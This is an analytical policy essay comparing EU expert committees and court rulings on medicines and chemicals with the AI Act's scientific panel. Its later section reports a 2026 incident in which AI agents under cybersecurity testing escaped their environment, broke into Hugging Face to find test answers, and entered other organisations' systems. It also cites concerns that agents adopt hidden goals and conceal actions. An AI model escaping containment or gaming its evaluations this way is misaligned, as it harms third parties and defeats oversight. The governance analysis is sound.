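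The Commission can also influence which questions the committees answer. It has little scope to do this with medicines, because companies apply directly to EMA and the CHMP may by law judge only safety, efficacy and quality. It has much more scope with restrictions, because it decides whether to ask ECHA to prepare a proposal. Seven of the 22 restrictions planned in 2022, including one on PVC, had not begun by April 2026, so there were no RAC or SEAC opinions on them for the Commission to follow or ignore.

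A committee may also anticipate which opinions will be acceptable. The CHMP published 242 opinions between 1995 and 2002 and adopted 23 of them (10%) by majority vote. Gehring and Krapohl take the high rate of consensus as a sign that members agreed on the science and did not bargain for their governments. In their view, the Commission and the member states still influenced the committee without intervening, because a disappointed company or an outvoted member could alert them. The committee therefore had a reason to write opinions that were hard to attack.

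Gehring and Krapohl think this makes the opinions more scientific, and it may. But a committee that avoided conclusions it expected governments to resist would also usually reach a consensus, and its opinions would also pass without objection, so vote counts are not enough to tell the two kinds of committee apart. Earlier drafts would be better evidence, especially if they showed members softening a conclusion without new data.

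The Commission anticipates member states' objections. It told the Ombudsman that their positions, and the chances of a qualified majority, are "key elements" when it chooses what to put in a draft authorisation. It can therefore propose a weaker measure than a committee advised before any government has voted against the advice, and the final vote may then show broad agreement on the weaker measure.

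Translarna shows more about the CHMP's influence than routine approvals do. The CHMP acknowledged that patients badly needed an effective treatment, and the Commission was reluctant enough to send the opinion back, but it eventually did what the committee had advised. PFHxA is evidence that committee influence is limited, because the Commission wanted a narrower restriction than RAC and SEAC supported and was able to adopt one.

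### What this predicts for the AI panel

The AI panel lacks much of what makes the CHMP's opinions hard to ignore. A company cannot sell a new medicine until the Commission decides, so it has reason to complain about a delay. When the AI panel sends an alert, the model will often be on the market already, and its developer can continue to sell it if the AI Office does nothing. The developer's position is closer to that of a company that can use a dangerous chemical while it waits for an authorisation. The Office is therefore more likely to let an alert lapse, or close it quietly, than to reject the panel's advice openly.

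The two-week deadline for responding to an alert may not help much. The Commission had a legal deadline for chemicals too, and on average took almost five times that long over authorisations. The AI Office can also meet its deadline just by closing an alert, so a high share of alerts answered on time would be weak evidence that it had taken them seriously.

The AI Office may also act faster than the Commission does on chemicals, because it does not need a vote by the member states before it asks a developer for information, and it does not share every draft with a second department.

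Much will depend on how the AI Office handles new evidence that a developer submits in response to an alert, such as a filter that it says has solved the problem. In the Translarna case, the Commission passed the late data to the CHMP, which assessed them and was not persuaded. On restrictions, Hermann and colleagues complain that companies hold back information while the committees are working and then give it to the Commission when it is drafting the law. The AI Office may ask the panel for more information about an alert, but no rule requires it to show the panel the developer's reply, so it could close an alert because of a claim that the panel would have found weak.

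Researchers measuring the panel's influence should start counting when it sends an alert, not when the Office takes a decision. They could check after six months, say, whether the Office had requested documents, tested the model, required changes or done nothing. An investigation that finds no danger should count as following the panel, since the panel uses an alert only to ask the Office to look into a suspicion. Alerts about whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class would be the easiest to score, because the Commission either puts the model in that class or does not.

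Alerts should also be counted separately from the advice the Office requests. The Office will probably accept most suggestions on how to test models, for instance, because it asked for them and they require little of it. If it followed 20 such suggestions and closed three alerts without investigating, it could claim to have followed the panel 87% of the time. Yet the three alerts might be the only times the panel had asked it to do something it did not already want to do.

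## What the EU courts have required of experts and the Commission

Companies, governments and EU institutions can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision. The cases below began in the General Court, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance, and the losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges check whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the right procedure, gave adequate reasons and avoided a "manifest error", a mistake serious enough to make its conclusion implausible. They do not decide scientific questions themselves, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, but they can annul a decision because the committee opinion it relies on is flawed.

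These judgments do not show how often committees make mistakes, because only disputes worth the cost of a lawsuit reach court. In the General Court's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), on the pigment titanium dioxide, paint makers from several countries and trade associations from Europe and the United States opposed the Commission, five governments, ECHA, the European Parliament and the Council. Few people would pay for such a case over a restriction that was slightly too weak, even if it affected millions.

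### Departing from an opinion

The leading case on when an institution may reject scientific advice concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Bacteria in the animals could become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, which would make related human medicines less effective. Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 and sent its evidence to the Commission. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition was not persuaded that the antibiotic posed an immediate risk to public health in Denmark.

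The Council of national ministers banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed that December anyway. A working group of scientists was still studying resistance and was due to report in mid-1999, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a legal commentary on the case. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

Pfizer argued that the Council had assessed the risk wrongly and misused the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before the science is certain. The Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to UNEP (2002). But its judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), also requires an institution that disagrees with an expert opinion to explain why, giving reasons at least as scientific as the opinion's.

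The Council met this test because it cited Danish research and other expert bodies' reports on antibiotic resistance. It also relied on parts of the committee's own opinion, which it could do without accepting the committee's conclusion. The Council would probably have lost if it had cited only consumers' worries about antibiotics.

The court did not require the Council to follow the committee's advice, because scientists have expertise but are not accountable to voters. The Court of Justice later took a similar view in a dispute about residue limits for progesterone, a hormone used in veterinary medicine. A lower court had held the EU liable because the Commission had not acted on a favourable committee opinion. According to the legal database Lexploria, the Court of Justice found that the lower court had not explained why the Commission had to follow that opinion when other sources disagreed.

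In practice, the Pfizer test makes it easiest for the Commission to depart from a committee's advice when experts already disagree. If the committee's assessment is the only expert one, the Commission will struggle to justify a different conclusion with reasoning of the same quality, and sending the opinion back, as it did with Translarna, is safer.

### Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence

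Two months after its Pfizer judgment, the Court of First Instance explained in *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002) how judges should examine an opinion that the Commission has followed. The case concerned appetite suppressants related to amphetamines.

The CHMP, then under a different name, reviewed these medicines in 1996. They could cause a rare and usually fatal lung disease. Patients lost 2 to 5 kilograms on average over a short treatment and regained weight as soon as they stopped. The committee still considered the benefits greater than the risks, provided the companies changed the product information, and the Commission agreed.

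In 1999 the committee reached the opposite conclusion about the same substances. It had no new evidence on how well they worked and did not think the risks had changed. But it now counted only long-term weight loss as a benefit and cited a new consensus among doctors. In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the authorisations.

The court annulled the withdrawals, holding that the Commission had no power to order them. It also examined the committee's opinion in detail. It said that judges could not replace the committee's assessment with their own, but could check whether the opinion was consistent, gave reasons, and showed a "comprehensible link" between the findings and the conclusions. If the committee departed significantly from an expert report that a company had supplied, it had to explain why, especially where the science was uncertain.

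The judges then read the guidelines that the committee had cited as proof of the new consensus. The guidelines recommended long-term treatment of obesity, which could combine diet, exercise and medicines. They did not say that a medicine was ineffective if patients could take it for only three months. The committee's own guidance also closely resembled a passage in its 1996 report. The judges could find this mistake by carefully comparing the opinion with its sources, without any knowledge of obesity.

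The court would have accepted new, "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubts about the medicines' safety or efficacy, even without proof that they were dangerous. Alternatively, the committee could have acknowledged in detail that its 1996 assessment was wrong. This standard protects companies from a committee that simply changes its mind, but makes it harder to withdraw a medicine that the committee should never have supported.

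The Court of Justice of the European Union (2003) upheld the annulment because the Commission had lacked the power to act. It therefore did not need to rule on how the lower court had examined the science. Artegodan later sued for damages and lost, so winning an annulment does not guarantee that a company will be compensated for its losses.

### The density of titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide makes paint, plastics and toys white. In 2016 France's food and environmental safety agency, ANSES, proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. In September 2017 RAC agreed by consensus to recommend the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. The Commission applied this classification to powders in which at least 1% of the particles were no more than 10 micrometres across.

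The main evidence came from rats. According to ECHA's *Background document to the Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling* (2017), studies of workers did not suggest a link with cancer, although they had weaknesses. One rat study, which the courts call the Heinrich study, was particularly important to RAC's conclusion. It used only female rats, and the concentration of dust varied during the experiment.

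Scientists have to interpret such a study carefully because almost any dust can damage lungs if there is enough of it. Cells called macrophages normally swallow particles and carry them out of the lungs. In lung overload, these cells contain so much dust that they slow down and eventually stop, and the lungs become inflamed. If the overload was excessive, the rats' tumours might have been caused only by the amount of dust in their lungs.

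RAC checked this with a calculation named after the toxicologist Paul Morrow. Morrow proposed that macrophages begin to slow down when dust fills about 6% of their volume and stop moving when it fills about 60%. Researchers can weigh the dust in a rat's lungs, but they need its density to calculate its volume.

RAC used the density of solid titanium dioxide particles. The crystal dimensions in ECHA's document imply a density of 3.9 to 4.3 grams per cubic centimetre, depending on the crystal type. But very small particles form clumps (agglomerates) with gaps between them, so the same weight of dust takes up more space.

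The table shows how much this can matter. It uses round numbers, not RAC's data, and assumes that a macrophage with a volume of 1,000 cubic micrometres has swallowed a billionth of a gram of dust.

| Form of the dust | Density (g/cm³) | Volume (µm³) | Share of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid particles | 4.0 | 250 | 25% |
| Clumps that are 60% gaps | 1.6 | 625 | 62.5% |

At the density of solid particles, the macrophage is slow but still working, while at the second density it has passed the point at which Morrow expected it to stop. Using the first density therefore makes the overload look smaller and the study more reliable.

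In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. It found that RAC had not taken the clumps into account and that its conclusion about the overload was therefore implausible. It also held that the law allows a substance to be classified as a carcinogen only for its intrinsic properties, whereas the harm here came from the amount of dust in the lungs. France and the Commission appealed.

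Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, thought the General Court had gone too far. She wrote, "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists" (quoted in Kila 2025, *Titanium Dioxide*). In her view, RAC knew about the clumps and had chosen the standard density anyway. She accepted that RAC had not clearly explained this choice, but did not think this proved that it had ignored the problem.

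According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the court agreed that the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the density was appropriate. But it held that the General Court was right that RAC had failed to consider everything relevant. Nothing in the opinion showed that RAC had taken the clumps into account when it chose the density, so the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It did not rule on the argument about intrinsic properties.

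RAC might therefore have saved the classification with a short explanation. If it had written that it had considered the clumps and still preferred the standard density, and had given scientific reasons, the judges would have had to accept those reasons if they were plausible, even if other toxicologists disagreed.

The line between experts overlooking a factor and reaching a wrong answer is less clear than the court suggests, since judges need to know some science to see that the clumps are relevant. Weimer and Morvillo argue in *Out of balance* that the General Court's 2022 judgment overstepped the limits of judicial review and continued a broader trend since Pfizer. Kila, whose law firm advises companies on EU regulation, calls the final ruling a significant win for industry and welcomes the demand for reasoning that courts can check. In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*,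 the campaign group foodwatch criticises the final ruling as contradictory and likely to encourage more lawsuits.

Neither judgment found titanium dioxide safe. In *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide’s classification*, Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, describes the evidence as unclear, partly because studies tested particles of different sizes, structures and coatings. The companies had contributed to this uncertainty. ANSES complained that their registration did not clearly report which forms of titanium dioxide it covered, so nobody could tell how the hazard varied between forms. Companies can therefore benefit in court from gaps in an assessment after supplying incomplete information themselves, though this does not excuse RAC's omission.

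### The Commission's own check on alternatives

In the titanium dioxide case, the Commission had followed an opinion with a gap in its reasoning. The Commission lost the lead chromate case because it had not resolved doubts about whether an authorisation met the legal conditions.

Lead chromates are bright, durable yellow and red pigments used in paint for structures such as bridges. Experts say they can harm children's brain development and cause lung cancer. DCC Maastricht, part of a Canadian pigment company, applied in November 2013 to keep selling them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021). Courthouse News reports that the company told regulators there were no viable alternatives, although some EU countries had banned the pigments more than 20 years earlier.

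Under REACH, an authorisation of this kind requires that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative is available. SEAC supported the application, and the Commission granted it in September 2016. But other manufacturers had told ECHA that they already sold safer pigments, and doubts remained about whether these worked equally well.

The Commission dealt with the doubts by attaching conditions to the authorisation. Customers could use the pigments only where they needed that level of performance, and had to report on possible substitutes. Sweden sued, and the General Court annulled the authorisation in March 2019. The court saw the conditions as a sign that the Commission had not finished checking for alternatives, because the Commission could not yet know that none existed if customers still had to work out whether they needed the pigments.

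The Court of Justice agreed in February 2021 that the Commission had not done enough to verify that there were no alternatives. ClientEarth's *Lead chromate and SEAC* explains that the Commission may ignore negligible uncertainties but should refuse the authorisation if more serious ones remain. The applicant has to prove that there is no alternative, so unresolved doubts count against the company.

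This is compatible with Artegodan, in which the court accepted that the Commission cannot carry out scientific assessments itself, because the Commission does not have to repeat SEAC's work. It has to notice when an opinion leaves open a question that the law requires the Commission to answer, and then ask for more evidence or refuse the authorisation. Officials could have seen without any training in chemistry that competitors said they sold a substitute.

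The ruling changed the Commission's practice. The Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) acknowledges that it had not previously considered whether an alternative was available "in general", as opposed to feasible for the applicant.

If the annulment had left the company without an authorisation, it would have become an applicant again and could probably have sold the pigments without conditions. The Court of Justice therefore reversed the General Court on this point and kept the unlawful authorisation in effect for the time being (VATupdate's *ECJ Research and Technological Development C-389/19 P Commission vs Sweden* (2021)).

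### When one expert's ties are enough

EU law requires expert bodies to be impartial in two ways. Their members must not actually be biased, and the procedure must have enough safeguards to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. A company relying on the second requirement does not need to prove that an expert changed the outcome, which the audits and counts of industry ties could not have proved.

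Pharma Mar, a Spanish company, wanted to sell Aplidin for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) recommended against it, and the Commission refused authorisation in 2018. The General Court annulled the refusal because of the interests of experts who had advised the CHMP. It reasoned partly that a university hospital with a centre for cell therapies counted as a pharmaceutical company, so the hospital's employees had a tie to industry.

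Germany and Estonia appealed, and the Court of Justice set aside this judgment in June 2023. It did not accept that one such centre made the whole hospital a company. The General Court's reading could have excluded many of the best medical specialists, because they work at hospitals that develop treatments. EMA was entitled to balance the need for impartiality and expertise.

The second case, D and A Pharma, concerned Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. After the CHMP recommended against it, the company asked for a re-examination. EMA had a standing advisory group on psychiatry but convened an ad hoc group of experts instead. One of them was the principal investigator in research on a competing treatment. The General Court dismissed the company's case, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise Hopveus. It held that the CHMP should have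 consulted the standing group, and that the expert's role in developing a competing product created a legitimate doubt about impartiality.

EMA could not defend the choice of expert by citing its own policy on interests, because the policy did not adequately exclude this kind of conflict. The auditors had mostly asked whether agencies had clear rules and followed them, but the court also asked whether the rules were strict enough. It annulled the decision even though the ad hoc group only advised the CHMP, which itself only advised the Commission.

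EMA's board adopted a revised policy in December 2024, which took effect in 2025. The policy brought the limits for people in advisory and ad hoc groups closer to those for committee members and gave more weight to work on rival products. The ruling also affected other medicines. It was one reason the Commission returned the Translarna opinion, and the Commission later withdrew its refusal of Aplidin so that EMA could assess it again.

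### What could reach a court from the AI panel

No EU court has ruled on the AI panel, so this example is an inference from these cases. Suppose the panel alerts the Commission to a model that can break into corporate networks, and the Commission orders the developer to restrict the model. The developer can challenge the order in court, where the Commission would have to defend its reasoning. If the Commission relied on the panel's alert, the judges would probably examine the alert too.

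The titanium dioxide case suggests what the courts would look for. The alert might rely, for example, on a test in which the model solved 30 of 100 hacking exercises, some of which had solutions on the internet. The model might have memorised those solutions during training, just as the rats' tumours might have come from too much dust. If the panel did not mention this possibility, the developer could argue that the panel had ignored a relevant factor. But if the panel had removed the exercises with published solutions and found that the model still solved 25 of the remaining 80, the court should leave the judgement to the experts.

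The alert itself needs less evidence than this, but the AI Office would have to fill any gaps in the evidence before it imposed restrictions. The lead chromates case suggests that the Office could not just attach a condition and leave the developer to find out whether the danger was real.

Impartiality could be a weaker point. The developer's lawyers can check all 60 members' declarations for ties to its competitors. Suppose a member's employer tests models for a rival company, and an alert passes by 31 votes to 29 with that member's support. The developer could cite the Hopveus case. The Commission could reply that the alert only started an investigation and that the restrictions rest on the AI Office's own tests. That argument would be stronger if the Office had repeated the important tests with people who had no such ties.

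If the AI Office closes the alert instead, there may be nothing to challenge, because EU courts generally review only acts that change someone's legal position. The developer would have no reason to sue, and the panel could not sue because it is not a legal person. A member state or the European Parliament would not have to show that the decision affected it directly, but it would still need a reviewable act. The Commission could argue that closing an alert changes nobody's rights, since the panel can send another.

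A court might still treat an alert like a competition complaint. Companies that complain to the Commission about a breach of competition law can challenge a formal rejection of their complaint. But competition law also gives them rights during the procedure, including the right to comment before the Commission rejects the complaint. The AI rules do not even entitle the panel to know why the Office closed its alert.

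The Pfizer test would therefore protect the panel's advice only when the Commission takes a decision that someone can challenge in court. Officials have to expect a well-funded lawsuit if they restrict a model, but probably not if they close an alert. The threat of a lawsuit could make the Office too reluctant to act, although it would also discourage the Office from restricting a harmless model on weak evidence.

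Even a successful case might come too late for a product that changes as fast as an AI model. The courts took more than two years to annul the lead chromate authorisation and nearly two more to decide the appeal. A complaint to the European Ombudsman might be more practical, because the Ombudsman can investigate poor administration even when there is no act that a court could review, as the inquiry into chemicals showed. The Ombudsman cannot order the Office to reopen an alert, but could ask it to explain why it closed one.

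## The AI panel's first six months and the limits of the comparison

On 16 July 2026, 45 days after the Commission appointed the AI panel, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. Later that month OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human guidance, were responsible.

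Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get from the test environment onto the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions to the test. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

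The AI Act set up the panel partly to warn the AI Office about dangers like these, so the panel's record since July is the best evidence so far of how it works.

### From the break-in to the panel's questions

The table counts the days from Hugging Face's disclosure. This slightly overstates the EU's delay, because nobody outside OpenAI could have known on 16 July whose agents were involved.

| Date in 2026 | Days since disclosure | Step |
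|---|---|---|
| 31 July | 15 | Commission officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic have briefed them |
| 2 August | 17 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the panel can send alerts |
| 26 August | 41 | The press reports the first formal requests for information |
| 21 September | 67 | A separate United Nations panel publishes a brief on the incident |
| 9 October | 85 | The AI panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
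| 6 November | 113 | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents |
| 23 November | 130 | The AI panel meets in person for the first time |

Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission had no power to demand more until 2 August. It first used that power in the last week of August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

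More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August. But most of these requests were probably not about safety. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the 30 or more companies had failed to publish summaries of their training data, and that the Commission asked them about that and about copyright. A separate set of requests dealt with security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received those, though Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, three days after the first press reports, which cannot be right.)

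According to the European Commission, the panel's special meeting on 9 October covered the incidents, monitorability and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability means how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, and recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors.

On 6 November the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press.

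The European Commission credits the panel with contributing questions to these requests but does not identify them. One may have been about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. The Commission also asked about those reports, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), four weeks after the panel had discussed the subject. But the AI Office's own staff follow the same research and might have asked anyway. To measure the panel's influence, outsiders would need to compare the Office's draft with the version it sent.

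Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gives the panel more credit, reporting that the Office followed the panel's advice when it asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. But the Office asked about those subjects in its August requests, about six weeks before the special meeting. Unless the panel had already advised on them over the summer, the article confuses the two rounds.

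The panel seems to have taken an informal route by adding questions to a letter that the Office was already writing. This is quicker than a formal request for documents, which needs the support of 20 members, but the Office decides which questions to send and who sees the replies. If the panel's members cannot read the replies, they will not know whether a company has avoided a question.

### What the panel has made public

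The Commission's web page on the panel, as updated on 5 November, lists the members with their biographies and declarations. It contains no opinion, recommendation, rules of procedure or qualified alert, and the announcement of the 23 November meeting mentions none either. The panel may have adopted rules that the Commission has yet to publish. The other two advisory bodies under the AI Act are the Advisory Forum, whose members come from companies, civil society and academia, and the AI Board. The Forum adopted its rules on 16 November and the Board endorsed new ones on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

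The lack of a published alert is weak evidence, because the AI Office does not have to publish alerts. There was also less need for one than usual, because the Office knew about these incidents before the panel could send one. But an alert would have started a two-week deadline, and the Office sent its specific questions to the companies 96 days after the panel's power to send alerts took effect.

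The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked much more openly. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the Hugging Face incident by 40 experts from all regions. They concluded that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed the system to do so. The most immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the experts were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control.

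Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member of the EU panel. Part-time experts can assess an incident in public within ten weeks, at least in an unedited first version. The EU panel has reasons to be more careful, since it advises an authority that may later have to defend a fine in court, and some of its evidence may be confidential. But these reasons apply mainly to accusations against a particular company, and would not prevent the panel from publishing its view on, say, how to isolate a model during testing.

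At its November meeting, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work. Members discussed evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could also suggest other topics "for discussion with the AI Office".

The Commission's list of members on 5 November included Alessandro Abate, who appears to be the Oxford computer scientist the Office has hired as its scientific adviser. If he keeps both roles, one of the 60 people voting on any alert will work for the office that receives it.

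### Where AI differs from pesticides and medicines

An AI developer can release a model without the approval that a pesticide or medicine needs, so it has less reason to answer the authorities' questions. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models without being asked.

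The Commission can now demand access, so its position is stronger than it was in May. But it has to start the process itself and show that it needs what it asks for.

The summer's incidents also happened during testing, so requiring approval before sale would not have prevented them. EU law regulates the testing of medicines separately, and a company may not give an experimental drug to volunteers until national authorities and an ethics committee have approved the trial. The AI Act has no equivalent and largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico disagreed, arguing that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this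 as an open question, and a court may have to settle it.

If the official is right, the Commission can act after a model escapes but has no say in how the developer contained it. The rules on clinical trials, which start with a few volunteers and small doses, would be a better precedent for overseeing containment. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, suggested something similar at a conference in Dublin in October. He said developers should probably test new models offline first, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

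The older committees can also rely on standard tests. The OECD's guideline for cancer studies in rodents, for example, specifies at least 50 animals of each sex in every group. EFSA and RAC can argue about what the tumours in such a study mean, as they did over glyphosate, but they rarely have to design the study. The AI panel has to help develop the tests while advising on the results.

A test of an AI model is less reliable if the model can interfere with it. Laboratory mice have no influence over how a pathologist counts their tumours, whereas OpenAI's agents went looking for the answers. If they had found them without anyone noticing, OpenAI might have recorded a high score as proof of skill at hacking. (It would have been partly right, considering how they got the answers.)

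Another difficulty is that rare behaviour is hard to detect in tests. Three incidents in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If the risk were the same in every run, a tester would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an incident in 5,000 runs. In practice the risk varies a lot. Anthropic's models got out because someone had misconfigured the test environment, so the rate depends on the company's precautions as well as on the model, and experts need to examine both.

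This also makes it harder for a company to supply a complete dossier. A pesticide maker that hides an unfavourable study knows the study exists, but Virkkunen said AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. A developer could therefore answer every question honestly and still leave out the most important incident.

Finally, AI models change quickly. If the AI Office had started the CHMP's 210-day timetable on 16 July, with no pauses, it would have finished on 11 February 2027. By then the developer might have replaced the model, and an opinion on whether to allow the old one would be of little use. Advice on the developer's practices would stay useful for longer, because the same company will probably test its next model in a similar way. The November questions about what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed are therefore more useful than a verdict on the models involved.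 EFSA's general guidance is a close equivalent.

ECHA's restrictions are a closer match than medicines on most of these points, but they are also the slowest of the procedures compared here.

### How EMA assessed a COVID-19 vaccine in 76 days

EMA's assessment of the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine, the first COVID-19 vaccine authorised in the EU, is the best evidence that expert committees are not too slow for AI. Some people conclude otherwise from the committees' long procedures.

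Normally, a company completes its trials and submits all its data at once. In a rolling review, the CHMP assesses data in batches as they become available, before the company formally applies. The committee began with the vaccine's laboratory data on 6 October 2020, while the main trial was still running. The companies applied for authorisation at the start of December. EMA had planned to finish by 29 December but brought the meeting forward after receiving extra data the committee had asked for. The CHMP recommended the vaccine on 21 December, and the Commission authorised it the same day.

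The assessment took 20 days from the application but 76 days from the first batch of data, which is the fairer figure to compare with the usual 210 days. The Commission also saved time on the decision that follows, which normally takes up to 67 days.

The committee could be quick partly because the result was clear. In the main trial, eight of about 18,200 vaccinated people developed COVID-19, compared with 162 of about 18,300 who received a placebo, a reduction of 95%. The trial produced an answer within months because so many people were catching the disease. Everyone had also agreed beforehand on what to measure.

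EMA also organised the work differently. A task force of experts dealt with COVID-19 products, and national authorities gave the vaccine priority over other files. The assessors were salaried staff whose employers could move them to urgent work. The authorisation was conditional, so the companies had to keep supplying data and follow the trial's participants for two years. The CHMP could therefore accept some uncertainty, such as how long protection lasted, without treating the question as settled. The conditional authorisation became a standard one in October 2022.

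Some of this would work for AI. A developer could send the AI Office test results while still training a model, and the panel could examine them in batches rather than all at once around the release. The Office could update the assessment when the developer changed the model, much as EMA continued to receive data on the vaccine.

The AI panel also lacks other conditions that the vaccine committee had. BioNTech and Pfizer wanted a quick review because they could not sell the vaccine without one, while an AI developer gains little from sending early results that might count against it. The AI panel has no salaried assessors and no agreed measure of success comparable to a count of infections. If it learned that a new model escapes from a test environment half as often as the previous one, it would still have to decide whether that is safe enough, and the vaccine committee's experience would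 not help it much.

The pandemic also made the harm from delay unusually obvious. When a committee spends three more months on an ordinary file, nobody can count the people harmed, and no government moves staff to finish it sooner. The rolling review therefore shows how fast a well-staffed committee can work in an emergency. The PFAS restriction is a better guide to what happens when a large file competes with all the others.

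### Proposals for the panel

*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025), which appeared before the panel's members were appointed, is the most detailed published advice on choosing them. Zenner, who runs a German MEP's office but was giving his own views, objected to national quotas and reported that member states had pressed the Commission to accept them in return for approving the rules. He doubted that every small country had someone ready to judge the most advanced models. He thought earlier EU expert groups had contained too many generalists, with mixed results. He wanted specialists, above all people who test models independently of the companies that make them.

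The Commission appointed at least one member from every EU country, Iceland and Norway, but none from Liechtenstein, according to the published list. The minimum of one per country therefore determined the nationality of 29 members. Of the other 31, 20 come from those same countries and 11 from elsewhere, including the United States, Canada and China. Several members come from the organisations Zenner had in mind. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both of which test advanced models.

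The older agencies' record partly supports him. EFSA has recruited its panels for two decades without national seats. The CHMP reserves a seat for every country, but its members can call on the staff of a national medicines authority, so a member who knows little about a new cancer drug may have a colleague who specialises in it. The AI panel's members usually have no such office behind them, so the CHMP's example is weak support for national quotas on the AI panel. The maximum of three members per country is easier to defend, given that the committee that advised on BSE had a British majority.

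Claudio Novelli and co-authors, who study AI governance, have argued for simplifying the AI Act's advisory bodies. The bodies' work shows some sign of duplication. In one week in November, the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, attended meetings of both the Advisory Forum and the AI Board to discuss how the three bodies could work together. The EU is making a similar cut to EMA's committees, but not until 2028, so that reform is so far evidence only of what legislators expect to work.

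The benefits would depend on which bodies the EU combined. Merging the panel with the Forum would let company employees vote on alerts. One of the Forum's two chairs, for example, is an executive at a Portuguese AI analytics company and represents commercial members. EFSA hears from industry employees but keeps them off its panels, which supports closer contact between the panel and the Forum rather than a merger.

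Several governments want the EU to prepare for emergencies. Hungary proposed a network of national contact points and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Finland and Estonia asked for an EU plan for serious incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. EMA's experience strongly supports this. It had to improvise its task force in 2020, and an EU regulation made it permanent two years later. Security clearance can take months, so clearing evaluators before an incident would save more time than shortening any deadline afterwards. Some evaluators could come from the panel if the Commission paid them to be available.

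Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Dublin conference that there are more safety rules for a carton of milk than for AI, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so the proposal adds less for them than it seems to. Virkkunen described a harder problem, which is that companies report only the incidents they know about. Medicines regulators face the same problem, and they collect reports of side effects from doctors and patients as well as from manufacturers. An AI equivalent would let the victims of an attack report directly to the AI Office. Hugging Face, for example, noticed and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause.

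In November the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They asked the Commission to go beyond requests for information if necessary, as far as imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results. The glyphosate case, with its missing rat study, supports the request for verification but supports fines less, because the EU's remedy for missing studies was a register.

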